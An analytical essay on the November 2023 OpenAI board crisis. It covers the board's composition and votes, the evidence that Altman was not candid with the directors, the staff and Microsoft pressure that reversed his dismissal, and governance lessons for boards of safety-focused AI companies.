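# Lessons from the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis for people who govern AI companies with safety in mind

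## The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and late the following Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. As part of the agreement, three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats.

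The episode is particularly relevant to people who want AI companies to put safety ahead of profit, because OpenAI's directors had about as much formal power as such people could ask for. The directors had no fiduciary duty to investors, the independent ones held no stake in the company, and the board could remove the chief executive without anyone else's approval. It removed Altman, but the removal lasted less than a week.

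### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. Its stated purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that acts largely on its own and outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Donors gave it $130.5 million, according to *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter by legal scholars, nonprofit groups and former employees who opposed a later restructuring. By 2019 OpenAI's leaders thought they would need billions of dollars.

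OpenAI kept the charity and put a business underneath it. OpenAI (2019) called this business a "capped-profit" company, in which investors and employees could earn a return up to a cap and anything above it went to the charity. For the first round of investors, the cap was 100 times their investment. All investors and employees agreed in writing that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter, a public statement of its principles, came before their own financial stake. Only a minority of directors could hold such stakes, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

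The charity's directors, known as the nonprofit board, were at the top of OpenAI's structure. According to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), the charity fully owned the entity that governed the for-profit business, and Microsoft held a minority share in that business. The directors owed their fiduciary duty (the legal duty to act with care and loyalty) to the charity's mission. Altman told Congress in May 2023 that the charity's "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors," in testimony quoted in *Not for Private Gain*.

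Unlike shareholders in an ordinary company, OpenAI's investors could not vote out the board, as Confino (2023) explained during the crisis in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*. Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no board seat. The outsiders with legal authority over the directors were the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who can enforce a charity's purpose.

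Emails and memos that came out in court years later correct that picture in two ways. First, investors did have some formal rights. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 of the court documents, describes an internal memo of June 2019 that gave investors approval over "Major Decisions", such as a change of structure, a merger or a dissolution. GeekWire does not list dismissing the chief executive among these decisions. Investors voted in proportion to their money, and Microsoft had an effective veto because it had supplied 85% of the total. Second, the cap was looser than it sounds. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, wrote in July 2019 that it was larger than 90% of public companies and that she was not sure it was "terribly constraining".

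OpenAI has since replaced this structure. According to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, the charity is now called the OpenAI Foundation and controls a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public benefit alongside its shareholders' interests.

### Four votes

Six people sat on the nonprofit board in early November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman (president and board chair) and Ilya Sutskever (chief scientist). The other three were independent directors: Adam D'Angelo (chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora), Tasha McCauley (a technology entrepreneur) and Helen Toner (of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology). The BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* pointed out that this was an unusually small board for a company reportedly valued at $80 billion.

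The board had nine members at the start of 2023. The day after the dismissal, Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* pieced together the membership from tax filings and archived web pages. Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, left in January, citing possible conflicts with his investments. Shivon Zilis, a former adviser to OpenAI, left in March and gave no public reason that Loeber could find. Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, left in July to run for president. The board did not replace them, and Loeber wondered whether it was too deadlocked to agree on successors.

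Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were the four who dismissed Altman. Here is how far four votes would have gone at each point in the year, if a decision takes a simple majority of sitting directors:

| 2023 | Directors | Majority | Do four votes carry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | 9 | 5 | No |
| After Hoffman left (January) | 8 | 5 | No, a tie at best |
| After Zilis left (March) | 7 | 4 | Yes |
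| After Hurd left (July) | 6 | 4 | Yes |

The number of votes needed for a majority fell to four in March, and Hurd's departure did not lower it further. Loeber claims that the dismissal would have been less likely if even one of the three departed directors had stayed. A seventh director's vote against it would not have changed the result, because four votes would still have been a majority. But Loeber could still be right, because all four votes were necessary, and a seventh director could have stopped the dismissal by talking one of the four out of it or by tipping off Altman.

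In October 2025, lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath for *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a charity. He said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year before the dismissal, but it had not been feasible. He had been waiting for a time when "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam", which came about after several directors left.

The independent directors held only three of the board's six seats, so they needed Sutskever's vote to dismiss Altman. The four of them also removed Altman and Brockman from the board, which left four directors, three of them independent. When Sutskever changed sides the following Monday, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still had a majority, so they did not give way because they were outvoted.

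### From the vote to the settlement

- Thursday 16 November: The four directors voted to dismiss Altman and to make Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. They told Murati that night.
- Friday 17 November: They told Altman at noon, Pacific time, and published the news at once. The announcement by OpenAI (2023) gave a single reason, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It also said that Brockman would lose the chair but keep his job. Brockman resigned within hours.
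- Saturday 18 November: Microsoft's lawyers drew up papers for a new subsidiary that could take in Altman and whoever followed him, GeekWire found.
- Sunday 19 November: The board replaced Murati, who had been pushing to rehire Altman and Brockman, with a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. That night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said publicly that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team.
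- Monday 20 November: Staff sent the board a letter. They would leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Murati signed it, and so did Sutskever.
- Tuesday 21 November: Altman and the remaining directors, with Shear as go-between, negotiated over a new board. Late that evening in California, already Wednesday 22 November on the East Coast, OpenAI announced what PBS's *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board* (2023) quotes as an "agreement in principle" for Altman's return.

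Published counts of how many people signed the letter differ. Fan and Nguyen give nearly 670 of 700 employees (96%). Confino, writing late on the Monday, gives more than 700 of roughly 750 (about 93%). Good Morning America later reported that nearly all 800 signed. If more than 700 people signed, the staff cannot have numbered 700, so the lowest figure is probably an early count from a day when people kept signing. The share who signed hardly depends on which count is right. Foley & Lardner's *Navigating Board Turbulence* (2024) puts it at over 90%, which is the safe figure to use.

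The settlement created a board of three: Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only remaining member of the board that had dismissed Altman. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman also returned to the company, but neither regained his board seat. The new directors promised an independent review of the events. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board, according to messages from Altman and Taylor that OpenAI published.

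Altman did not return entirely on his own terms. For three and a half months he answered to a board he did not sit on, while the law firm WilmerHale examined his conduct. When the review ended in March 2024, the new board expressed full confidence in him. On 8 March, OpenAI (2024) announced that he was rejoining the board along with three new directors, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo.

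### How far to trust the record

Almost everyone who has described these events had a stake in them. Altman, Toner and McCauley have all given public accounts. They know things that nobody else does, but each also has a decision or a reputation to defend. It is reasonable to give such accounts the most weight where they agree with an opponent's, or where the speaker concedes something awkward.

Most of the detail first came from press reports, which often relied on unnamed sources. A few of these reports can now be checked against court documents. Axios' *Sam Altman returns to OpenAI's board* (2024) reported that Microsoft had one minute's notice of the dismissal. According to the exhibits that GeekWire read, Murati phoned Nadella and a colleague 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman. During Sutskever's testimony, a lawyer read him sentences from a March 2025 *Wall Street Journal*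 article. Sutskever confirmed that he had been waiting for the balance of the board to change. He denied having expected the employees to cheer, and said he had thought they would not feel strongly either way. He had never spoken to the reporter. In both cases the press had the outline right but a vivid detail wrong. Two checks are not many, but I would guess that the same is true of much of the other reporting.

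The WilmerHale review drew on dozens of interviews and more than 30,000 documents, according to the summary that OpenAI released, which is far more evidence than any journalist had. But OpenAI did not publish the report itself, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman Rejoins OpenAI Board of Directors* (2024) noted, so outsiders cannot see what supports its findings. Taylor and Summers oversaw the review, and text messages in the court exhibits show Altman himself proposing them for the board, with Taylor to handle the investigation. This makes the review look less independent. However, the same messages show Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, objecting that Summers was too unpredictable to be given power over Altman's future, an objection that would make little sense if the outcome was fixed. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt either man's independence, though he was too far removed from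 the review to judge it.

The sworn testimony is the best evidence available on many points, because lying under oath is a crime and lawyers for both sides could question the witnesses. But Sutskever, testifying two years after the events, often answered that he did not remember. He also still held a financial interest in OpenAI and thought that OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. The documents are also slanted. Elon Musk, who brought the case, co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and now owns a competitor, xAI. GeekWire cautions that the exhibits are a partial record, which Musk's side selected to support his claims.

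The trial did not settle who was telling the truth either. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of evidence in Oakland, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued after the three-year time limit. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, as Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports. Because the claims failed on timing, neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity's purpose, which both men deny. The verdict therefore does not clear Altman of what the directors said about him or mean that a court has accepted the testimony against him.

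Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff announced an appeal immediately after the verdict. Fortune reported that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult, because the date by which Musk should have sued is a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer. Even a successful appeal would revive only Musk's claims about a charitable trust and unjust enrichment, which do not concern whether the four directors were right to dismiss Altman.

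## Testing the evidence, deciding and explaining the dismissal

A board that suspects its chief executive of misleading it is in a difficult position, because most of what it knows about the company comes from the chief executive. Toner made this point in May 2024 in her most detailed interview about the dismissal, on the podcast the TED AI Show. She said that for years Altman had withheld information, misrepresented what was happening at OpenAI and sometimes lied outright to the board. Altman replied that he "very significantly" disagreed with her recollection. Two years later, in court, he rejected testimony that portrayed him as dishonest and called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*).

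### What the directors said they knew

Toner gave four main examples. Later in 2024, *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examined each one and judged most of them ambiguous or undocumented. The trial has since added evidence on several of them.

Toner said the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from Twitter. She also said so under oath, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Zilis, then a director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a launch without any communication with the board, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports. She is not a neutral witness, because she now works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. Altman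 says nobody expected ChatGPT to be a big event. The model behind it had been available for about eight months, and he says he had talked a lot with the board about release plans. Some employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT, and the highest guess was 100,000. There is good evidence that the board wasn't told about the launch in advance, but it isn't well established that this was significant. According to the LessWrong evaluation, it would be a big deal if Altman had broken a specific rule or expectation set by the board, and nobody has made such a rule public.

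Altman also personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, which surprised the directors when they found out, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Toner complained that he had meanwhile claimed to have no financial interest in the company. OpenAI says that putting the fund in his name was the quickest way to start it, that this was always meant to be temporary, and that he had no financial interest in the fund. By April 2024 he no longer owned it. The LessWrong evaluation found no public statement in which Altman denied having any financial interest in OpenAI. He had told the Senate in 2023 that he had "no equity in OpenAI". Under cross-examination at the trial, he acknowledged an indirect stake through an investment by the start-up incubator Y Combinator, Tech Brew reported. His lawyers called the cross-examination "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations". The board had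 good reason to want to know about the fund, whether or not he stood to gain from it, given OpenAI's limits on directors with financial stakes.

On safety, Toner said only that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Some details have since come out. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the board in winter 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. He also did not mention that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. Murati testified that Altman similarly told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the company's deployment safety board. She checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and testified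 that what Altman had told her was untrue. Her testimony deserves some weight because it was sworn and she wanted Altman to stay, but it concerns what he told her, not what he told the directors.

In her remaining example, Toner said that Altman lied to other directors to push her off the board after she co-wrote a research paper he disliked. The New York Times, citing unnamed people, reported that he had told directors McCauley wanted Toner gone, and that McCauley called that claim "absolutely false". Sutskever has since testified that he discussed Toner's removal with Altman and at one point supported it. His testimony makes it fairly clear that her removal was under discussion, but the evidence for the alleged lie is still Toner's word and unnamed sources.

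McCauley's testimony was more general. She spoke of "buckets of concerns", which The Mendocino Voice (2026) lists as resistance to oversight, lies, and worries that senior leaders had expressed. She also said the board was hearing about a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty. Toner, too, testified that the cause was "a pattern of behavior" rather than a single event.

The LessWrong evaluation looked for a single piece of conclusive evidence and found none, though it conceded that this may be the wrong test for a pattern. Toner argued that Altman could always explain away any one incident, and that after years of this the directors stopped believing him. Her argument is reasonable if the incidents were reported by separate sources. Ten incidents reported by one person are much weaker evidence than ten reported by ten people, because if that one person misunderstood or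 exaggerated, all ten reports could be wrong.

### Sutskever's memo

Before the vote, Sutskever sent the three independent directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had already discussed these accusations with the directors, and that one of them, most likely D'Angelo, then asked whether he had screenshots. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati.

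OpenAI's lawyer went through the memo with Sutskever and asked how he had checked it. Sutskever had written that Altman was pushed out of Y Combinator for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this, relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, but Sutskever had not asked Lightcap about it. He had included a similar story about Brockman's previous job without asking Brockman. He had not spoken to Kwon about the safety review either, and did not know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through it. The memo suggested people the directors might want to talk to, but he did not know whether anyone had followed this up and recalled no discussion with the other directors about doing so. He had fully believed Murati, and when asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, he answered, "It didn't occur to me."

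Toner later said on the TED AI Show that Y Combinator had fired Altman. Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder, publicly denied it. He said Y Combinator had told Altman to choose between running it and running OpenAI's new for-profit business, and Altman agreed to leave. Some LessWrong readers thought such an ultimatum still amounted to a firing. But Toner had stated a contested story as fact, and this was one of the main reasons the LessWrong evaluation ended with less confidence in her judgement of Altman than before.

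None of this shows that the memo was wrong. Asked about the safety review, Sutskever said he had learned no facts since then that changed his view, but had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He had some firsthand knowledge at the time, and testified that Altman had told him and a colleague conflicting things about how the company would be run. His testimony also doesn't prove that the independent directors checked nothing, since he could only speak to what he knew. Toner described weeks of intensive discussion and direct conversations with two executives. But the WilmerHale review found that the board had acted without a full inquiry, and Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters".

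The directors knew firsthand what Altman had and had not told them about ChatGPT, the fund and the safety committee, and could compare it with documents. They needed the memo mainly for the charge that he manipulated his executives, and for that charge they depended heavily on Murati.

Murati criticised Altman's conduct but testified that she wanted him to remain chief executive. She testified that he said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", and that he was sometimes deceptive and undermined her. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Hayden Field, The Verge, 2026) reports that she had put some of her complaints to him directly in a document of September 2022. Fortune (2025) cites an Atlantic article in which she told staff in 2023 that she did not feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI". Yet she described her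 concerns as "completely management related". In 2024 her lawyer denied that she had approached the board to get Altman fired or had supported its decision. Murati said she had given feedback when directors asked for it, and that Altman had already heard all of it.

Toner remembers the conversations differently. She said that two executives, whom press reports identified as Murati and Sutskever, told the board that Altman was the wrong person to lead the company to AGI and that he would not change. Murati may have said something close to this without wanting the board to dismiss Altman. Either way, the directors do not seem to have found out beforehand whether she would defend a dismissal in public.

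### Keeping the plan secret

To find that out, the directors would have had to tell Murati what they were planning, and they told almost nobody except their lawyers. Toner said they were sure that once Altman had any inkling of the plan, he would do everything in his power to undermine them. Sutskever gave a similar reason for not sending Altman the memo: he thought that if Altman knew about the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever sent the memo to the independent directors as a disappearing email because he feared leaks.

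The LessWrong evaluation accepts that the directors were right to worry, but notes that chief executives normally resist dismissal and can do so by acceptable means. Warning Altman was more dangerous because he would have needed to win over only one of the four directors, and Sutskever did change sides within days.

Secrecy probably helped the board reach a decision, but it also made the decision harder to defend. The most obvious problem was that Altman had no chance to respond, which was unfair to him and deprived the directors of information. In 2023, they could have heard his explanation of the startup fund and checked it against the records, before OpenAI gave the public its own version in February 2024.

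Staff and investors were unprepared too. *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps* (MacLellan, 2023) quotes Jo-Ellen Pozner, a management professor, who said that a Friday afternoon announcement left no time for the conversations that would have reassured employees, and that "it just looks fishy". Evan Epstein, who runs a business law centre in San Francisco, was astonished that neither the big investors nor the board's own chair had known. Nadella got only a few minutes' warning, and it came from Murati rather than the board.

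The worst consequence may have been the loss of Murati's support. She learned on Thursday night that she would be running the company on Friday. According to Toner's testimony, as Field reports it, Murati told the board that she did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless it could "legitimize" the decision. Toner thought that Murati could have done this herself by telling her team how much her own conversations with the directors had contributed to the decision. Toner said that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati says that she feared the company would fall apart and that she pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Toner may be right about Murati's influence, but criticising a boss in private, as Murati had, is very different from agreeing to replace him at one night's notice.

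### The public explanation

WilmerHale later concluded that the board's announcement, which said Altman was not "consistently candid", accurately described the board's decision and its reasons. But that phrase gave employees and investors nothing they could check, and other explanations soon appeared. Over the weekend the company told staff that the dismissal was not a response to malfeasance or to anything about its financial, business, safety or security practices. It attributed the dismissal to a "breakdown in communications", MacLellan reports.

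On Sunday the board said in a second statement, which Field quotes, that Altman's lack of transparency had "undermined the board's ability to effectively supervise the company". This was better than the first statement because it explained why candour mattered so much to this board, but it still gave no example and came two days late. Murati texted Nadella that she was not putting her name on a statement that seems to have been this one.

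In their letter, staff complained that the directors had never provided "any written evidence" despite many requests for specific facts. The directors had a 52-page memo, and Murati, who had supplied most of its screenshots, was the first to sign the letter. Altman complained of mixed messages that weekend, texting Murati to ask why the directors had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back" if they were so convinced that he had to go. Murati's replies show that the directors had by then explained their reasons to her privately and at length, when she was already trying to bring Altman back. The rest of the staff had only the public statements.

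In a 2025 episode of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, Toner gave several reasons for still not saying more. She said that former directors have confidentiality obligations that former employees do not, and that lawyers could compare her statements and exploit small discrepancies. People had also told her things in confidence, and a full account would involve others unnecessarily. These reasons apply better to 2025 than to the week of the dismissal, when Musk had not yet sued, though protecting sources applies to both. Toner has said that employees were afraid of retaliation from Altman, and almost any example of how he treated executives could have pointed to Murati or Sutskever. The directors also had lawyers, whose advice may also have kept them from saying more, but that is a guess.

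The need to protect sources does not explain why the board said nothing about ChatGPT or the startup fund. The directors had no informant to protect there, and Toner talked about both on a podcast six months later.

The silence also allowed false stories to spread. Reuters reported that employees had warned the board in a letter about a research breakthrough called Q*, and that the letter had contributed to the dismissal. Toner says the story was "totally false" and that the board never got such a letter. She did not correct it earlier because the research was still confidential.

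### What WilmerHale found

According to the summary of the review on OpenAI's website, the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" in dismissing Altman, but his conduct "did not mandate removal". The board had acted on a shortened timetable, without notifying key stakeholders in advance or giving Altman a chance to address its concerns. It had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company.

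A board can be free to dismiss someone without being required to, and according to the LessWrong evaluation, "mandate" probably meant "legally mandate". Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, therefore reads too much into the finding by taking it to mean that the board should not have fired Altman. The published findings do not establish whether the dismissal was a good decision. As Gerut points out, they also do not explain what caused the "loss of trust" between Altman and the directors.

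WilmerHale also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, finances, or statements to investors. Arguing against Toner and McCauley in The Economist, Taylor and Summers cited this finding as showing that no safety concern had made it necessary to replace Altman. But the finding is compatible with Toner's complaint, which was that the board could not rely on what Altman told it about safety processes. Directors who lack reliable information about those processes cannot tell whether the products are safe.

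David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, took a similar view at the trial. According to The Mendocino Voice, he testified that a board should not accept a chief executive skipping a safety review and misleading people about it, even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer was assuming that Musk's lawyers, who were paying him $1,500 an hour, could prove this had happened.

The new directors' decision to keep Altman is evidence in his favour. The LessWrong evaluation argues that they would have dismissed him if WilmerHale had found something egregious, and that at least five of them presumably read the report. Taylor and Summers added that they had found him "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact. But the directors had also seen what happened the last time a board dismissed him, which must have made them want stronger grounds for doing it again. The new board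 did strengthen the conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. Both changes relate to the old directors' complaints that they had not known Altman owned a fund and that executives had not felt comfortable speaking up.

### What else the board could have done

The board's earliest remedy would have been to require, in writing, advance notice of major releases, disclosure of every director's financial interests, and a report of each safety committee decision. With these rules in place before November 2022, launching ChatGPT without notifying the board would have been a clear breach. Directors who liked Altman could also have voted for the rules, so passing them would not have required a majority willing to dismiss him. Toner said that the board had already been trying to set up better structures and processes. But a duty to report does not make the reports accurate,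 so directors in this position also need information that does not pass through the chief executive, such as minutes sent directly by the safety committee and private meetings with the general counsel.

A formal warning would have given Altman the hearing he never got. The directors could have sent him written questions about matters they knew firsthand, without mentioning Murati or Sutskever, and told him what had to change. Good answers might have made the dismissal unnecessary, and false ones would have given the board a document to show staff and investors. But the warning would also have told Altman that his job was at risk, when the directors needed every vote to remove him. According to Toner, the executives had said there was no point in giving him feedback. A warning therefore makes most sense before the directors are seriously considering dismissal.

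Outside counsel could have tested the memo by interviewing Kwon, Lightcap and the other people Sutskever named. An inquiry as large as WilmerHale's could hardly have stayed secret. A few interviews would have been quicker, but Altman might have heard about any of them, especially as these people worked for him. The board could have reduced that risk by suspending Altman first and announcing an inquiry with a fixed end date. Employees might still have revolted, but they would have been objecting to an investigation instead of an unexplained dismissal, and the board could have reinstated him afterwards without its members having to resign. The drawback would have been weeks of uncertainty with a popular chief executive on leave.

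Preparing a statement of reasons before the vote is the easiest step to defend, because the directors and their lawyers could have drafted it without telling anyone else. They would have had to work out which examples they could document and disclose, and they would have had an answer ready when Murati asked for a justification. Publishing the statement would have been riskier. Altman might have sued, and specific claims invite rebuttal. The LessWrong evaluator thought slightly better of Altman after reading Toner's examples. The main objections were to the Y Combinator story and to the weight Toner put on ChatGPT and the startup fund. The board could have avoided the objection to the Y Combinator story by including only what the directors knew at first hand. To answer the other objection, it would have had to explain why directors with OpenAI's mission needed to know about the launch and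 the fund.

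## The board's power over the chief executive, staff and investors

Nobody outside the board could legally overturn Altman's dismissal. The directors reversed it themselves, after a negotiation in which they needed the staff and Microsoft far more than either needed the board.

### What each side could do if talks failed

The staff could leave together. By the end of Monday, 747 of 770 employees had signed the letter to the board, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They wrote that they "may choose to resign", but added that they would do so "imminently" unless every director stepped down. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* quotes their statement that Microsoft had assured them that there were jobs for everyone. Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a handful of other researchers had already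 resigned on the Friday.

Microsoft made it much easier for the rest of OpenAI's team to follow. By Saturday evening its lawyers had prepared the papers for a subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and could file them when the state office opened on Monday. GeekWire found that Microsoft estimated it would cost about $25 billion to absorb the team and match their pay and unvested equity (shares they had been promised but did not yet own). That is an average of about $32 million for each of 770 people.

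Nadella did not want to spend this money, which was nearly twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. He said in his deposition that hiring the team was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that losing them all to competitors would have been worse. Microsoft also stood to lose a lot if OpenAI failed. In a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, Brad Smith had projected a $92 billion return on the investment, according to GeekWire's report of Nadella's testimony. But Nadella told the court that Microsoft would still have had its stake in the technology if OpenAI had imploded, as Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud* reports.

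The directors could keep their seats and go on refusing to take Altman back. They had found another chief executive, and they briefly discussed a merger with Anthropic, a competitor. In theory they also had leverage over Microsoft, which under the contract at the time would have lost access to future models if OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI. This was little use in November 2023, because hardly anyone would have believed the declaration, and Microsoft could still have hired the people who were going to build those models.

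So if the talks had failed, most employees would have moved to similar jobs at Microsoft for similar pay, and the directors would have had undisputed control of a company with almost no staff. Without Microsoft's offer, the staff could still have left, and Murati was worried about losing researchers to Google DeepMind or to Musk. But they would probably have gone to different employers, and each would have had to weigh the risk of leaving alone.

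### "Consistent with the mission"

The board's remaining threat was to let OpenAI fail. During the negotiations, a lawyer for OpenAI warned the directors that the company could collapse because of the dismissal. Toner replied, "That would actually be consistent with the mission," which startled some of the executives.

She explained the remark a few weeks later in a Wall Street Journal interview, republished by Kanebridge News as *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*. She said the lawyer had claimed that the directors would breach their fiduciary duties if they did not resign immediately and the company then fell apart. She took this as an "intimidation tactic". She had meant that the charity's mission came first and did not, by definition, require OpenAI to exist. She added that the directors had all worked hard to keep the company going.

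Sutskever, who was there, remembers the executives making the argument about the company's collapse. He testified that Toner said something to the effect that a collapse would be consistent with the mission, and he thought she had put it even more directly. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying the company would serve the mission, but "at that point in time, the answer was definitely 'No' for me."

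The AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus defends Toner in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* by distinguishing what the board preferred from what it was prepared to do in the worst case. As evidence that the board preferred to save OpenAI, he points out that the directors gave way when nearly all the employees threatened to leave.

Toner was right that the directors' duty was to the mission, and a charity that could never let its business fail would have no power over it. But closing OpenAI would have helped the mission only if the work had stopped or moved somewhere safer. Given Microsoft's offer, the same people would have kept building the same kind of models for a company with no charity above it. Sutskever's answer therefore seems right for that week.

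The remark also hurt the board, because employees who think a board is willing to destroy their company have a strong reason to remove the board. The staff quoted the remark in their letter as one of their grievances. Murati texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits", so she evidently believed that they might let it happen. Even so, she was the first to sign the letter a few hours later.

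### Why the staff signed

The most obvious motive for signing is money. Employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the sale was in its final stages and could have closed as soon as the following month. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the sale would continue once Altman was back. These reports show that the employees had a lot to lose, but not that they signed for this reason. Sutskever, who also had a stake, testified that he was not worried about losing it.

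The timing was bad for the board. If the directors had waited until the share sale closed, employees would have had one less reason to fight the dismissal. But employees would still have held other shares, and a delay would have given Altman more time to find out about the plan.

Employees showed their loyalty to Altman and Brockman before anyone organised a letter. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted the two men to say they would resign. Some employees may have been loyal partly because they had heard only one side. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that the directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees and describing an "evil coup". The directors were in a poor position to answer because they had explained so little in public.

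Others signed because they feared what would happen to OpenAI. Murati testified that the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", Khaleej Times reports. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed only because she expected the staff to end up at Microsoft otherwise, and she thought Microsoft would be even less devoted to safety.

Campbell's testimony is evidence against explaining the revolt purely by greed. She wanted roughly what the board wanted, but still concluded that she should help reverse its decision. Musk's side called her as a witness, so she had no obvious reason to make the letter look better than it was. We can't tell from her case how many others reasoned as she did, but it means that a board cannot count on safety-minded staff to support it if they think the alternative to the chief executive is worse.

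Once people expected most of their colleagues to leave, these motives would have reinforced one another. An employee who did not care about Altman still had to consider whether the company would survive, and their shares would keep their value, without everyone else. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, and people familiar with the matter told the Journal that the directors were surprised. They had apparently considered whether staff liked Altman, but they also needed to consider what each employee would do if the others left.

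### Microsoft's influence without a seat

Microsoft influenced the crisis through its offer of jobs to OpenAI's staff and through Altman's wish to keep its support. Its formal rights, including a veto it held because it had made 85% of investors' contributions, did not give it a vote on who ran OpenAI.

On the Tuesday, Altman texted Nadella, Scott and later Smith about who should join the new board. They discussed 14 possible directors, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. The court first released the messages with most of the names redacted, but the full version came out at the trial. GeekWire reports that Scott gave a "strong strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google Cloud. Nadella objected to her and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, and testified that he did so because both had ties to Microsoft's competitors. His own suggestions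 included Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who joined the board the following March.

Nadella told the court that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had started these discussions, and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. The messages support the first claim, since Altman asked whether particular people would be "ok with you". The second claim is formally true, and Summers got a seat even though Smith thought he was too risky. But Altman later asked the Microsoft executives whether they could "live with" the final three, which suggests that their views mattered. Their objections carried extra weight because Microsoft was offering to employ the whole company.

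Musk's lawyer asked why none of the people Nadella suggested for the board had a background in safety. Nadella answered that he did not think safety was the problem. He wanted directors with enough "maturity to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up", and he called the old board's handling of the dismissal "amateur city". An investor could reasonably want this, but the board's job was to judge whether OpenAI was serving its mission. Campbell testified that she was concerned the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones.

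### What the old board still obtained

The directors met only some of the staff's demands. The staff's letter had called for every director to resign, but D'Angelo stayed. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back without their board seats, and Altman had to accept an outside investigation.

The old board could get these concessions because the other side also wanted to avoid a breakdown. Microsoft would have had to spend $25 billion on an outcome Nadella disliked, and the staff preferred staying at OpenAI to joining a new subsidiary. Only the sitting directors could lawfully hand the company over. Altman complained to Microsoft about the terms ("it's bullshit but i want to save this"), so they were probably close to the most he would accept.

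But most of what they won was temporary. The investigation ended in March 2024 and Altman rejoined the board. The concession that lasted was D'Angelo's seat, which he still held in May 2026. A board in this position might do better to ask for lasting concessions, such as a right to publish the investigation's report or a say in choosing later directors.
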